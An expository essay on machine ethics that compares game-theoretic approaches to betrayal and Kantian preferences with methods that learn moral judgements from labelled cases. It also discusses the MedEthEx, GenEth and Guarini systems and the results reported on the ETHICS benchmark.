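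Experimental evidence suggests that people care about this difference when they are the ones who might be betrayed. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) compared trusting a stranger with taking an equivalent risky bet. As Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe the payoffs, participants could take $10 for certain or a risk that would pay either $15 or $8, and had to name the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk. Someone interested only in their average winnings would accept 2/7, or about 29%. Participants asked for 37% on average when the risk was a lottery, and substantially more when the risk was that another person would prove untrustworthy. Bohnet told Harvard Magazine, in *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, that taking a risk on nature is very different from taking one on another person. The experiment measures how much people dislike being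 betrayed, but it doesn't show what player 2 ought to do.

A designer could still put betrayal into the utilities, as a consequentialiser would, because only one path leads to each leaf of a tree. Subtracting 120 from player 2's utility at (50, 150) is enough to make him return the money. However, someone has to decide which leaves are betrayals. That depends on what player 1 gave up by trusting player 2, and finding this out requires solving the game to see how it would otherwise have gone. Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue that solving the game and judging what the players owe each other have to happen together.

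### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) had already proposed such a solution concept in *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*. As Conitzer and colleagues summarise it, the method is to solve the game repeatedly, changing the players' preferences each time in light of the last solution. After each round, player 2 wants player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution, unless that would leave player 2 with less than he would have received in it.

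The summary is informal, and the formal definition may differ from it in detail. Taken literally, it gives the following results on the small tree:

1. Both players are selfish, and the solution is (100, 0).
2. Player 2 now wants player 1 to finish with at least $100. If she gives $50, he has to return $100. If she gives $100, returning $100 is enough, and he keeps $200. She would therefore finish with $100, $150 or $100 by giving $0, $50 or $100. She gives $50, and the solution is (150, 50).
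3. He now wants her to finish with at least $150, as long as he can have at least $50. If she gives $100, returning $100 is too little and returning $300 leaves him with nothing, so he returns $200. She gives everything, and the solution is (200, 100).
4. Only (200, 100) gives her at least $200 and him at least $100, so nothing changes and the procedure stops.

The designer never had to mark a leaf as a betrayal, and the same steps work on a different story. In his slides for *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes a parking game whose payoffs seem to be as follows. A driver waiting for a parking spot can stay put, for payoffs of (3, 0), or move aside for the car behind. The second driver can then drive past, for (4, 1), or steal the spot, for (0, 3). If both drivers are selfish, they end at (3, 0), because the first knows the second would steal the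 spot. In the next round, the second driver wants the first to have at least 3, so he drives past, and she can safely move aside.

But the result depends on details that seem morally irrelevant. Suppose player 2 can return multiples of $50 instead of $100, and the rest of the trust game stays the same. In the second round he then returns only $50 after a gift of $50 and $100 after a gift of $100, so player 1 finishes with $100 whatever she gives. The game stays at (100, 0) if she gives nothing and ends at (100, 200) if she gives everything, and further rounds don't improve her position. When player 2 could return only multiples of $100, she finished with $200.

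Ties like this one are a known difficulty. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, points out that small perturbations can't deal with a player's indifference, because her choice may matter a great deal to others, whose responses may then matter a great deal to her. He suggests breaking ties by looking at the other players' utilities, for instance by a tit-for-tat rule. That would settle which gift player 1 makes but wouldn't give her any of the profit.

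As described, the 2008 concept protects a player who trusts from losing by it but gives her no claim to a share of the gain. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) treats an equal division of the gain as fair. A gift of $100 creates $200 of new money, so an equal division gives (200, 100). The procedure reached that outcome on the small tree only because player 2 couldn't return smaller amounts. The concept also doesn't prevent plain greed. If player 1 could divide $100 however she liked and player 2 had no move, she would keep everything in the first round, and no later round would give her a reason to share.

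Economists had built solution concepts for related purposes before 2008. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended Matthew Rabin's work on reciprocity to games that unfold in steps, and proved that an equilibrium of their kind exists. This matters for generality because a procedure can't guide a machine in cases where it has no solution. But they set out to explain how people behave, and people who repay kindness often repay unkindness too, while a designer might want a robot to repay only kindness.

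### What the tree leaves out

The 2008 concept covers only two-player games with perfect information, in which everyone can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess. Both restrictions are hard to remove. With a third player, ensuring that one person doesn't lose by trusting you may mean that somebody else does. With hidden moves, player 2 may be unable to tell whether player 1 gave him the money or the computer took it from her, and what he owes her seems to depend on which happened.

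Some moral differences don't appear in a game tree. Conitzer and colleagues give the case of a runaway train that will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. Many philosophers and other people think that diverting the train is wrong because it does harm, while leaving it alone merely allows harm. But the tree has just one decision with two branches, and one person dies on each. If players 2 and 3 swap names, the tree is the same. The labels "divert" and "do nothing" have no formal role, so a solution concept that works from the tree alone can't forbid diverting the train while allowing player 1 to leave it alone.

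The paper's remedy is to mark one action at every decision point as "passive", which in this case is leaving the train alone. A solution concept could then treat harm through active choices more strictly, though someone would still have to decide how much more strictly. It can also be unclear which action is passive. If an automatic system will divert the train unless player 1 presses a button, then doing nothing kills player 3, and a designer could reasonably label either action passive.

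*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017) proposes getting such weights from experiments. It takes the difference between what subjects do and what selfish players would do, expresses it as a number called a "Kantian value", and adds it to the payoffs. There is little reason to expect a value measured in a trust game to be right for a decision about trains.

Solutions could also take account of what people deserve. Conitzer and colleagues think a solution concept like the 2008 one might already do this if what people deserve depends only on what they did earlier in the game. If it depends on something outside the game, such as a player's criminal conviction, the game tree needs extra information.

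Later work has relaxed some of the restrictions, but for a different task. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) developed a logic for stating that an agent or a coalition faces a dilemma, meaning that it is forced to choose consciously which of several statements will be true, such as "Alice dies" or "Bob dies". The logic covers games with perfect or imperfect information, and can limit how much the agent may sacrifice, which a utilitarian would measure in civilian casualties. A machine could use it to recognise that it faces a dilemma, but would need another method to choose between the options.

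### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) took a different approach, which keeps maximisation and changes what the agent maximises. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight to her own payoff and some to the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does. If *π*(*x*, *y*) is her payoff when she plays *x* and the other player plays *y*, then her utility is

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

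An agent with *κ* = 0 is selfish. As *κ* approaches 1, she increasingly acts on a version of Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the formula works. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does. For *homo moralis*, cooperating with a cooperator is worth (1 − *κ*)2 + *κ*2 = 2, while defecting is worth (1 − *κ*)3 + *κ*1 = 3 − 2*κ*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2*κ* and defecting is worth 1. In both cases she cooperates if *κ* is more than one half.

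If the reward for exploiting a cooperator falls from 3 to 2.5, she cooperates with a cooperator when *κ* is more than one third, but still cooperates with a defector only when *κ* is more than one half. With *κ* = 0.4 she therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, although her utility function contains no rule about reciprocity. The function also differs from a consequentialised one, because *π*(*x*, *x*) is usually the payoff of an outcome that doesn't happen.

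Even a small *κ* can sometimes change the result a lot. In an example from Conitzer's slides, two agents each supply part of a service, choosing a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The worse part determines the quality of the whole. Both agents care mainly about the whole but have a slight incentive to supply the worse part. If both choose 100, each gets 111, but an agent who drops to 90 gets 112. Undercutting the other agent pays at every level above 0, so the only stable result is that both choose 0 and get 11. For *homo moralis*, dropping from 100 to 90 is worth 112(1 − *κ*) + 101*κ*, which is less than 111 once *κ* is above 1/11, so a weight of 10% on acting alike would let both stay at 100.

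The formula applies only where it makes sense to speak of the players "acting alike". It does in the prisoner's dilemma, because the players have the same options. In the trust game their options differ, since one player invests and the other returns money. The usual solution is to treat each player as equally likely to have either role and to compare complete plans, such as "invest if I'm first, return if I'm second".

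This gives an odd result in one of the trust games from Lu and colleagues' experiments. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30. If she invests and the second player returns a share, both get 50. If he keeps everything, he gets 90 and she gets 10. A person who is equally likely to be in either role gets 50 on average if everyone returns a share, and (90 + 10)/2, which is also 50, if everyone keeps the money. The Kantian part of the utility is therefore the same either way, while the selfish part is higher if he keeps everything, so *homo moralis* keeps the money for any *κ* below 1. On the 2008 approach as summarised above, the second player must leave the first with at least the 30 she would have had without investing, so he returns a share. Under the *homo moralis* formula, a betrayal is acceptable if the players were equally likely to be in either role and it doesn't reduce their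 total payoff.

*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) studies a related family of concepts, Kantian equilibria, in which players choose on moral grounds rather than by best response to one another. Istrate found that these equilibria can be computationally intractable, that failing to coordinate can greatly reduce players' payoffs, and that the concept extends poorly to games in general. Assuming that each player has an equal chance of occupying each role won't always solve this last problem, because some parties never change roles. For example, an AI system that approves loans will never apply for one.

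### Training a language model to be homo moralis

Lu and colleagues tried to give these preferences to a language model. They first had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o play three games with six sets of payoffs each. The games were a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's move, the trust game, and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and lowers both players' payoffs. The model cooperated almost every time and barely responded to changes in the payoffs. Instructing it to be selfish or moral changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond to incentives as either theory requires.

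The team then fine-tuned two copies, one to be selfish and the other to be *homo moralis* with *κ* = 0.5. Each copy trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, together with step-by-step calculations of the best plan, so it learned from worked answers and not from rewards. The calculations assumed that opponents cooperate as often as Van Leeuwen and Alger's human subjects did. Neither copy saw a trust game or an ultimatum game in training. The team ran 50 sessions for each model, with these average results:

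| | Dilemma: cooperates first | Dilemma: repays cooperation | Trust game: invests | Trust game: returns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subjects | 30% | 31% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Selfish copy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Moral copy | 98% | 89% | 99% | 88% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral copy's cooperation depended on the payoffs. It reciprocated cooperation every time under five of the six sets of payoffs, but only 32% of the time under the sixth. In that set, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 90 and the other player 10. If everyone exploited when moving second, the average would be 50, so the formula favours exploitation in that case.

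The preferences transferred less well to the other games. A selfish second player in the trust game has no reason to return anything, but the selfish copy returned money 55% of the time. In the trust game with payoffs of 90, 50, 30 and 10, where *homo moralis* should keep the money, the moral copy returned it every time. In the ultimatum game, Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian proposer offers an unequal split and accepts any offer, but the moral copy always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of the time. When the team estimated the moral copy's preferences from its choices, *κ* was 0.41, fairly close to the target of 0.5 and well above the original model's 0.05. But the estimate for guilt at being ahead of the other player was 0.44, where the training examples assumed 0, so the moral copy seems to have kept much of GPT-4o's original niceness.

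The pricing experiment raises more doubt about what the moral copy had learned. Lu and colleagues had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral copy priced well below the competitive equilibrium, and when the prompt encouraged collusion, it raised prices less than the other models did. The researchers present this as a sign that moral preferences may lead to more stable and competitive behaviour. But if two similar firms charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so the *κ* term ought to push prices up. The moral copy's low prices may benefit customers, but *homo moralis* doesn't explain those prices, because its formula doesn't include customers.

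In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both copies endorsed saving the larger number of people. The selfish copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk in it, but the moral copy's answers stayed the same, which fits the theory.

The study shows that a few hundred examples can change how a model plays, including in games it wasn't trained on, but not that the model now maximises the intended utility function. The starting point also matters, since two small reasoning models tested without fine-tuning, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

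### How general the methods are

All of these methods still need somebody to write the case out as a game. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues thought dilemmas would need an abstract representation because computers couldn't handle verbal descriptions well enough. That reason is weaker now that GPT-4o has played its games from plain English instructions, but those instructions listed every move and payoff. A household robot that overhears a secret has no such list. The person or machine that draws its game tree decides which options to include and whose losses to count in the payoffs.

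The 2008 concept applies to any two-player game tree with no hidden moves, whether the game is about money or parking. It has the generality that Conitzer and colleagues wanted, but only for one moral idea. They called for further concepts to cover other ethical concerns, and nothing since has combined betrayal, fairness, desert and the difference between doing and allowing in one solution concept. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) argues that the standard framework for trust games concentrates on the first player's decision to trust, although the moral question about betrayal is mostly about the second player.

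Conitzer's later work has turned more towards cooperation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by Conitzer and Oesterheld, proposes a research agenda for the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the agents that game theorists usually study. For example, programs can read each other's code. If a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the other selfish player has a reason to submit the same program, and both then cooperate. In his slides, Conitzer asks whether giving AI agents prosocial inclinations or ethics is a "genuine solution" or "wishful thinking".

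Arrangements of this kind may well prevent more harm between machines than a theory of betrayal would, because they work even when agents are selfish. They don't help a person who has already moved her car aside and can neither read the other car's code nor punish it. How the other car should then act is a moral question, and in some trust games the 2008 concept and *homo moralis* imply opposite answers.

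## How does a machine learn right and wrong from labelled cases?

Researchers who take the learning route train a machine on people's verdicts about particular cases instead of giving it a definition of betrayal or fairness. What the machine can learn depends on which cases and features the researchers choose, what they ask people to judge, and what kind of model they fit.

### A worked example

Suppose a household robot overhears things and has to learn when it is wrong to repeat them. The researchers record three features of each case, marking each feature 1 if present and 0 if absent.

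| Made-up case | Breaks a promise | Embarrasses the owner | Prevents an injury | People's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells a guest about a party it promised to keep secret | 1 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| 2. Tells a delivery driver about the owner's debts | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 3. Warns a neighbour about a gas leak it promised not to mention | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not wrong |
| 4. Tells a delivery driver about a diary it promised not to mention | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

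The model has a weight for each feature. It adds up the weights of the features present in an act and classifies the act as wrong if the total is above 0. A simple learning rule starts with all the weights at 0 and goes through the cases in order. If the model classifies a wrong act as acceptable, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every feature present. If the model classifies an acceptable act as wrong, the rule subtracts 1 from each of those weights.

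Case 1 raises the weight for promises to 1, and case 2 raises the weight for embarrassment to 1. Case 3 then scores 1 although people find it acceptable, so the weight for promises drops back to 0 and the weight for preventing an injury drops to −1. Case 4 scores 1, which is correct. On the second pass, case 1 raises the weight for promises to 1 again. The weights are now 1, 1 and −1, which fit all four labels.

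In a new case, the robot promised not to mention the owner's drinking, but it tells her sister in order to stop the owner driving home. All three features are present, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the model classifies the act as wrong. If most people disagree, the researchers can add the case to the training set with the label "not wrong" and run the learning rule again. This one extra label changes the weight for preventing an injury from −1 to −2 and leaves the other two weights at 1.

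But suppose people objected to cases 2 and 4 mainly because a delivery driver had no right to know. The model has no feature for who is listening, so training puts the weight on embarrassment instead. If the robot tells the owner's doctor about an embarrassing but harmless rash, the model classifies this as wrong. If the robot tells the driver that the house will be empty next week, the score is 0 and the model classifies this as acceptable. Changing the weights can't fix the first mistake without creating another, because telling the doctor about the rash and telling the driver about the debts have the same three feature values.

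A test on unseen cases may not reveal the problem. If every embarrassing disclosure in the test set also goes to a delivery driver, the model can get them all right just by detecting the driver. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) warned that the data must be large and varied enough to teach principles that carry over to new settings, rather than surface features that predict people's judgements only in the training set.

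### Choosing the features

Some domains have fairly obvious features. For a car about to crash, Conitzer and colleagues suggest the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a donated kidney, they suggest the urgency of the patient's need and the chance of rejection. Even these lists are open to dispute. For example, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it should matter that one patient has made a large donation to medical research.

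A general method needs features that make sense in many domains. A weight for the chance that a patient will reject a kidney, for example, doesn't help a household robot. Conitzer and colleagues point to the five moral foundations proposed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and to a longer list of morally relevant features by the philosopher Bernard Gert. If researchers describe both car crashes and kidney allocations in terms of harm and fairness, one model can learn from both and answer a question about a robot's gossip.

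General features are harder to assign, though. Anyone can look up a patient's age, but deciding whether the robot was disloyal when it spoke to the owner's sister is already a moral judgement. The machine has taken over little of the decision if a person must make that judgement every time, and if another model makes it, somebody has to train that model too.

Researchers can also ask the public which features should count, as Freedman and colleagues did in their surveys on kidney allocation. They left race out of the patient descriptions so the algorithm could not learn to use it, but acknowledged that subtler biases could remain. A feature that correlates with race could take over some of its influence, just as embarrassment stood in for the delivery driver.

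People bring much more than a list of features to moral learning. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that learning requires both input and a psychology that can use it. Newborns, for example, cry more at a recording of another newborn crying than at equally loud white noise. People also learn from what others tell them. The robot in the example has only three features and some verdicts, and nobody has told it why repeating the owner's debts was wrong.

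### What a label can record

The simplest label is "right" or "wrong". Researchers can also ask how wrong an act is, or train a model to estimate the probability that it is wrong. These are different quantities. Someone might be almost certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, but unsure whether switching off a patient's life support is permissible or gravely wrong. A machine that had only the probabilities would rank the lie as the more serious wrong. The share of people who call an act wrong is a third quantity, which measures how far they agree.

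A model also can't learn a distinction that the labels don't record. Nichols distinguishes thinking that people shouldn't do something from thinking that one is required to stop them. If a theft is labelled only "wrong", a robot can't learn from that label whether it should just refrain from stealing or also stop others from stealing.

Another possibility is to ask people to choose between two options, which saves them from having to use a numerical scale. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into one score per option. If options *i* and *j* have scores *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, the probability that a person chooses *i* is

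$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which three patients each need a kidney. For each pair of patients, 100 people choose who should get one. Patient *a* is chosen over *b* 63 times and over *c* 72 times, and *b* is chosen over *c* 58 times. If *a*'s score is set to 1.00, the best-fitting scores for *b* and *c* are 0.57 and 0.40.

These scores fit the data imperfectly, predicting choice rates of about 64%, 71% and 59%. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three observed rates. If it matched the first two exactly, *b* would have to beat *c* about 60% of the time, slightly more often than it did. The model also can't represent circular preferences. If people chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* at equal rates, all three would get the same score.

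The scores describe how often people choose one patient over another, but are easy to misread as measures of moral importance. If *a*'s score is two and a half times *c*'s, people choose *a* over *c* five times out of seven. It doesn't follow that saving *a* matters two and a half times as much. If all 100 people chose a patient expected to live 21 years over one expected to live 20, the best-fitting ratio between the patients' scores would be infinite, even if everyone thought the difference was tiny.

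Separate scores for *a*, *b* and *c* don't help rank a fourth patient whom nobody has compared with them. Freedman and colleagues therefore also estimated scores from a weighted sum of each patient's features. This version can score new patients, but like the robot's three weights, it can go wrong if the list of features leaves out something important.

### Guarini's network

A 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* described two early learning systems built on nearly opposite views of moral principles. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) tried to do without principles. Moral particularists think that the features of each case determine whether an act is right, without help from general principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing an attacker to save one's own life. A defender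 of principles would say that killing is wrong except in self-defence, while a particularist would appeal directly to the features of this killing. Guarini was following up a suggestion by the particularist Jonathan Dancy that neural networks might show how someone could learn to make such judgements without rules.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. Guarini trained one to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the motives and consequences. He concluded that nontrivial classification might be possible without principles, but that reclassification, or changing an earlier verdict, was more problematic.

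Guarini (2013) describes a later version in more detail in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. The network receives a case one phrase at a time through eight input units. A hidden layer of 24 units builds a representation of the whole case, using another 24 units that store what came before, and a single output unit gives the verdict. The 326 training and test cases include Jill killing Jack to make money (impermissible) and Jill killing Jack in self-defence and saving many innocent lives (permissible).

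The later version gives some idea of how a person might come to revise a judgement. Judith Thomson imagined a woman who wakes up connected to a violinist, who will die if she disconnects herself. Some people think she may disconnect herself but that abortion after rape is wrong, because disconnecting is letting die and abortion is killing. Guarini chose labels to match this view. The trained network classified a case resembling a very difficult pregnancy after rape as impermissible, as intended, but the hidden-layer activity for that case was closer on average to the activity for the permissible cases. He suggests that people may be more open to changing their minds about cases like this. That is a hypothesis about people, and the network can't detect the tension or correct it without new training.

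The network also cannot output reasons for its classifications. Guarini studied the hidden layer by drawing each case as a cone whose position, size, direction and colours represented 14 dimensions of the 24-unit activation pattern. He found it useful to describe the result with contributory standards, which hold that a feature counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other features. These standards are modest general principles, and in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he raised concerns about Dancy's suggestion that such networks fit particularism.

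### MedEthEx and GenEth

The other system, MedEthEx, used cases to find a principle. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) started from W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which we should try to fulfil but which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so the team wanted a machine to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

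The team chose a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An expert scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The team trained the system on four of the 18 possible cases. For each duty, the table shows the right action's score minus the other action's.

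| Reason for refusal and treatment | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious belief; life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| False rumours; drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Denial of having cancer; chemotherapy that gives a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Depression; simple surgery that could transform the patient's life | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

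MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Under the rule it found, the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any failure to prevent harm or a serious loss of benefit.

The team rejected a simple weighted sum of the duties because no positive weights give the right answer in every case in the table. Let the weights be *n* for harm, *b* for good and *a* for autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires *a* to be less than *n* + *b*, but the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be more than 4(*n* + *b*), which is impossible if *a* is less than *n* + *b*. This result depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 for autonomy instead of +2, weights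 of *n* = 1.8, *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5 would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

Four cases were enough partly because the answer to an extreme case also answers milder ones. If the health worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will die, the worker should also respect every fully autonomous refusal with less at stake, and these make up half of the 18 cases. The expert has also solved a large part of the moral problem before learning begins, by deciding whether a religious refusal is fully autonomous when a refusal out of depression is not.

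Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other domains and let the list of features grow. GenEth starts with no features, and an ethicist supplies them along with the cases. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. In the robot example, the contradiction between the doctor and delivery driver cases would have prompted somebody to add the listener as a feature.

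One domain was a car that can take control from its driver. GenEth used six cases to learn a rule with five alternative conditions, and an ethicist can trace each condition to a case that supports it. One condition favours the action that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favours the action that prevents more harm to people. If the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, the first condition favours taking control to stay in the lane, while the second favours leaving her in control. No training case set these considerations against each other, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the rule.

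To test GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions across four domains. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists worked on the project. Without that ethicist, who agreed every time, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, noted that machine ethics still had no benchmarks for comparing systems, so such results were hard to generalise beyond each experiment's conditions.

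The choice of duties is also open to challenge. *GenEth* accepts that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, but their agreement on cases does not show that Ross's framework is the right one. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to secure a satisfactory level of expected welfare.

### Readable reasons or richer descriptions

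Mistakes are easier to find in a model whose reasons we can read. Freedman and colleagues argue that unless we know why an act is wrong, we can't justify controversial decisions or check whether the system is working properly. Anyone who looks at the robot's weights can see that embarrassment counts against telling a doctor, and can ask why it should. Finding the same mistake among Guarini's 24 hidden units would take much more work. Anderson and Anderson chose logical rules partly because people can read them, and they describe the explanatory power of one common alternative, the support vector machine, as "next to nil".

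However, a readable model's explanations can refer only to its own features. An explanation from MedEthEx can state that a refusal was not fully autonomous, but not why depression made it so, which may be the point the patient disputes. A model that works from a full written description could use the patient's history, or the fact that the robot was speaking to a doctor, even if nobody had listed them as features in advance.

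Such a model may also rely on the wrong details. A project published by AI Safety Fundamentals (2024) changed the correct answers to written moral situations by making small edits, some only three to five words long. The text classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. Because the model has no list of features to inspect, researchers need tests like this to find out what it has missed.

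Some researchers hope to use interpretable models to study black-box ones. A project funded by the John Templeton Foundation is collecting people's decisions in hundreds of complex dilemmas, with detailed notes on each dilemma's features. The team plans to fit interpretable models to individuals' choices, fit similar models to the choices of black-box AI systems, and look for differences. This could reveal that a system gives the same answer as a person for a different reason, provided that the notes include the feature that accounts for the difference.

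## How well do models trained on written moral judgements perform?

Models can now learn from moral cases written in ordinary sentences. In 2017 Conitzer and colleagues thought the technology of the day could not do this, so they wanted to reduce each dilemma to a list of features. Pretraining made it possible within about three years. A pretrained language model learns to predict words in a huge collection of text, and in doing so picks up a good deal about what words mean and how the world usually works. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples.

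Nobody then has to list the features in advance, but researchers have to work out what the model has learned from how it answers.

### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark called ETHICS, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | What the model has to decide | Example |
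|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | A teacher should give students feedback, but needn't cook them dinner |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits what somebody did | Eric holds the lift door for a running man: polite |
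| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating a sour apple beats eating a laundry pod |
| Commonsense | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | "I broke into a building": wrong |

Crowdworkers wrote most of the scenarios after passing a qualification test. Other workers then relabelled them, and the team discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. It also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise what most English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain find obvious.

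The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several models, first on the normal test set and then on a harder one. The team fine-tuned all of them except GPT-3, which got only a few examples in its prompt.

| Part | Random guessing (either set) | GPT-3 | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
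| Deontology | 6.3 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |

The low figures for justice, deontology and virtue are partly due to strict scoring. Questions in these parts come in groups of four or five that differ by a few words, and a model scores only if it gets the whole group right. Random guessing would get a group of four yes-or-no questions right about 6% of the time. If ALBERT's mistakes were independent, its 59.9% for justice would mean it answered about 88% of the individual questions correctly.

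The drop from the normal test set to the harder one is more worrying. The team built the harder set by filtering examples to reduce superficial cues, such as a word that happens to appear mostly with one label. RoBERTa's commonsense score fell from 90.4% to 63.4%, and BERT-base scored slightly below chance. GPT-3 lost only about seven points and had the best score on the hard commonsense set. This suggests that fine-tuning had taught the other models some superficial patterns in the dataset as well as some morality. But this filtering also tends to keep the questions that models like BERT get wrong, so the comparison probably overstates GPT-3's advantage.

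Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 long scenarios that had divided Reddit readers, to test whether models would be less certain about contested cases than clear ones. When one contested and one clear case were picked at random, RoBERTa was less certain about the contested case 69% of the time, BERT-large 58% and ALBERT 56%, compared with 50% by chance. A system meant to refer disputed cases to a person couldn't have relied on these models to find them.

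### Learning a utility function from ranked pairs

The utilitarian part of ETHICS is of special interest here, because it trains a model to produce the one thing that expected utility theory leaves to the designer. The model reads a scenario *s* and outputs a number *U(s)*. Workers have ranked pairs of scenarios, and whenever they ranked *s*<sub>1</sub> above *s*<sub>2</sub>, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

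$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1)-U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is small when *U(s<sub>1</sub>)* is well above *U(s<sub>2</sub>)* and large when the order is wrong. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each scenario's score set to *e*<sup>*U(s)*</sup>. Under that model, *σ*(*U(s<sub>1</sub>)* − *U(s<sub>2</sub>)*) is the probability that a person prefers *s*<sub>1</sub>. Here the trained model computes each score from the scenario's text.

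RoBERTa's utilities separate many pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones, but some of the rankings are absurd. Winning $100,000 gets 15.2, $101,000 gets 14.9 and $101,101 gets 11.5. Under the formula, these scores imply about a 98% chance that a person would prefer $100,000 to $101,101. A half-full cup gets 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scores higher than the narrator being in a severe car accident. One likely reason for this last result is that workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them, and the pairs shown in the paper differ by only a few words. A model can learn from such pairs that cancer news is worse on a wedding day than on a birthday, but very little about how a car accident compares with the end of humanity.

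These errors would greatly affect the choices of an agent that maximised expected utility. A lottery with an 80% chance of winning $100,000 and a 20% chance of a half-full cup has an expected utility of 0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 12.2, so the agent would choose it over a certain $101,101.

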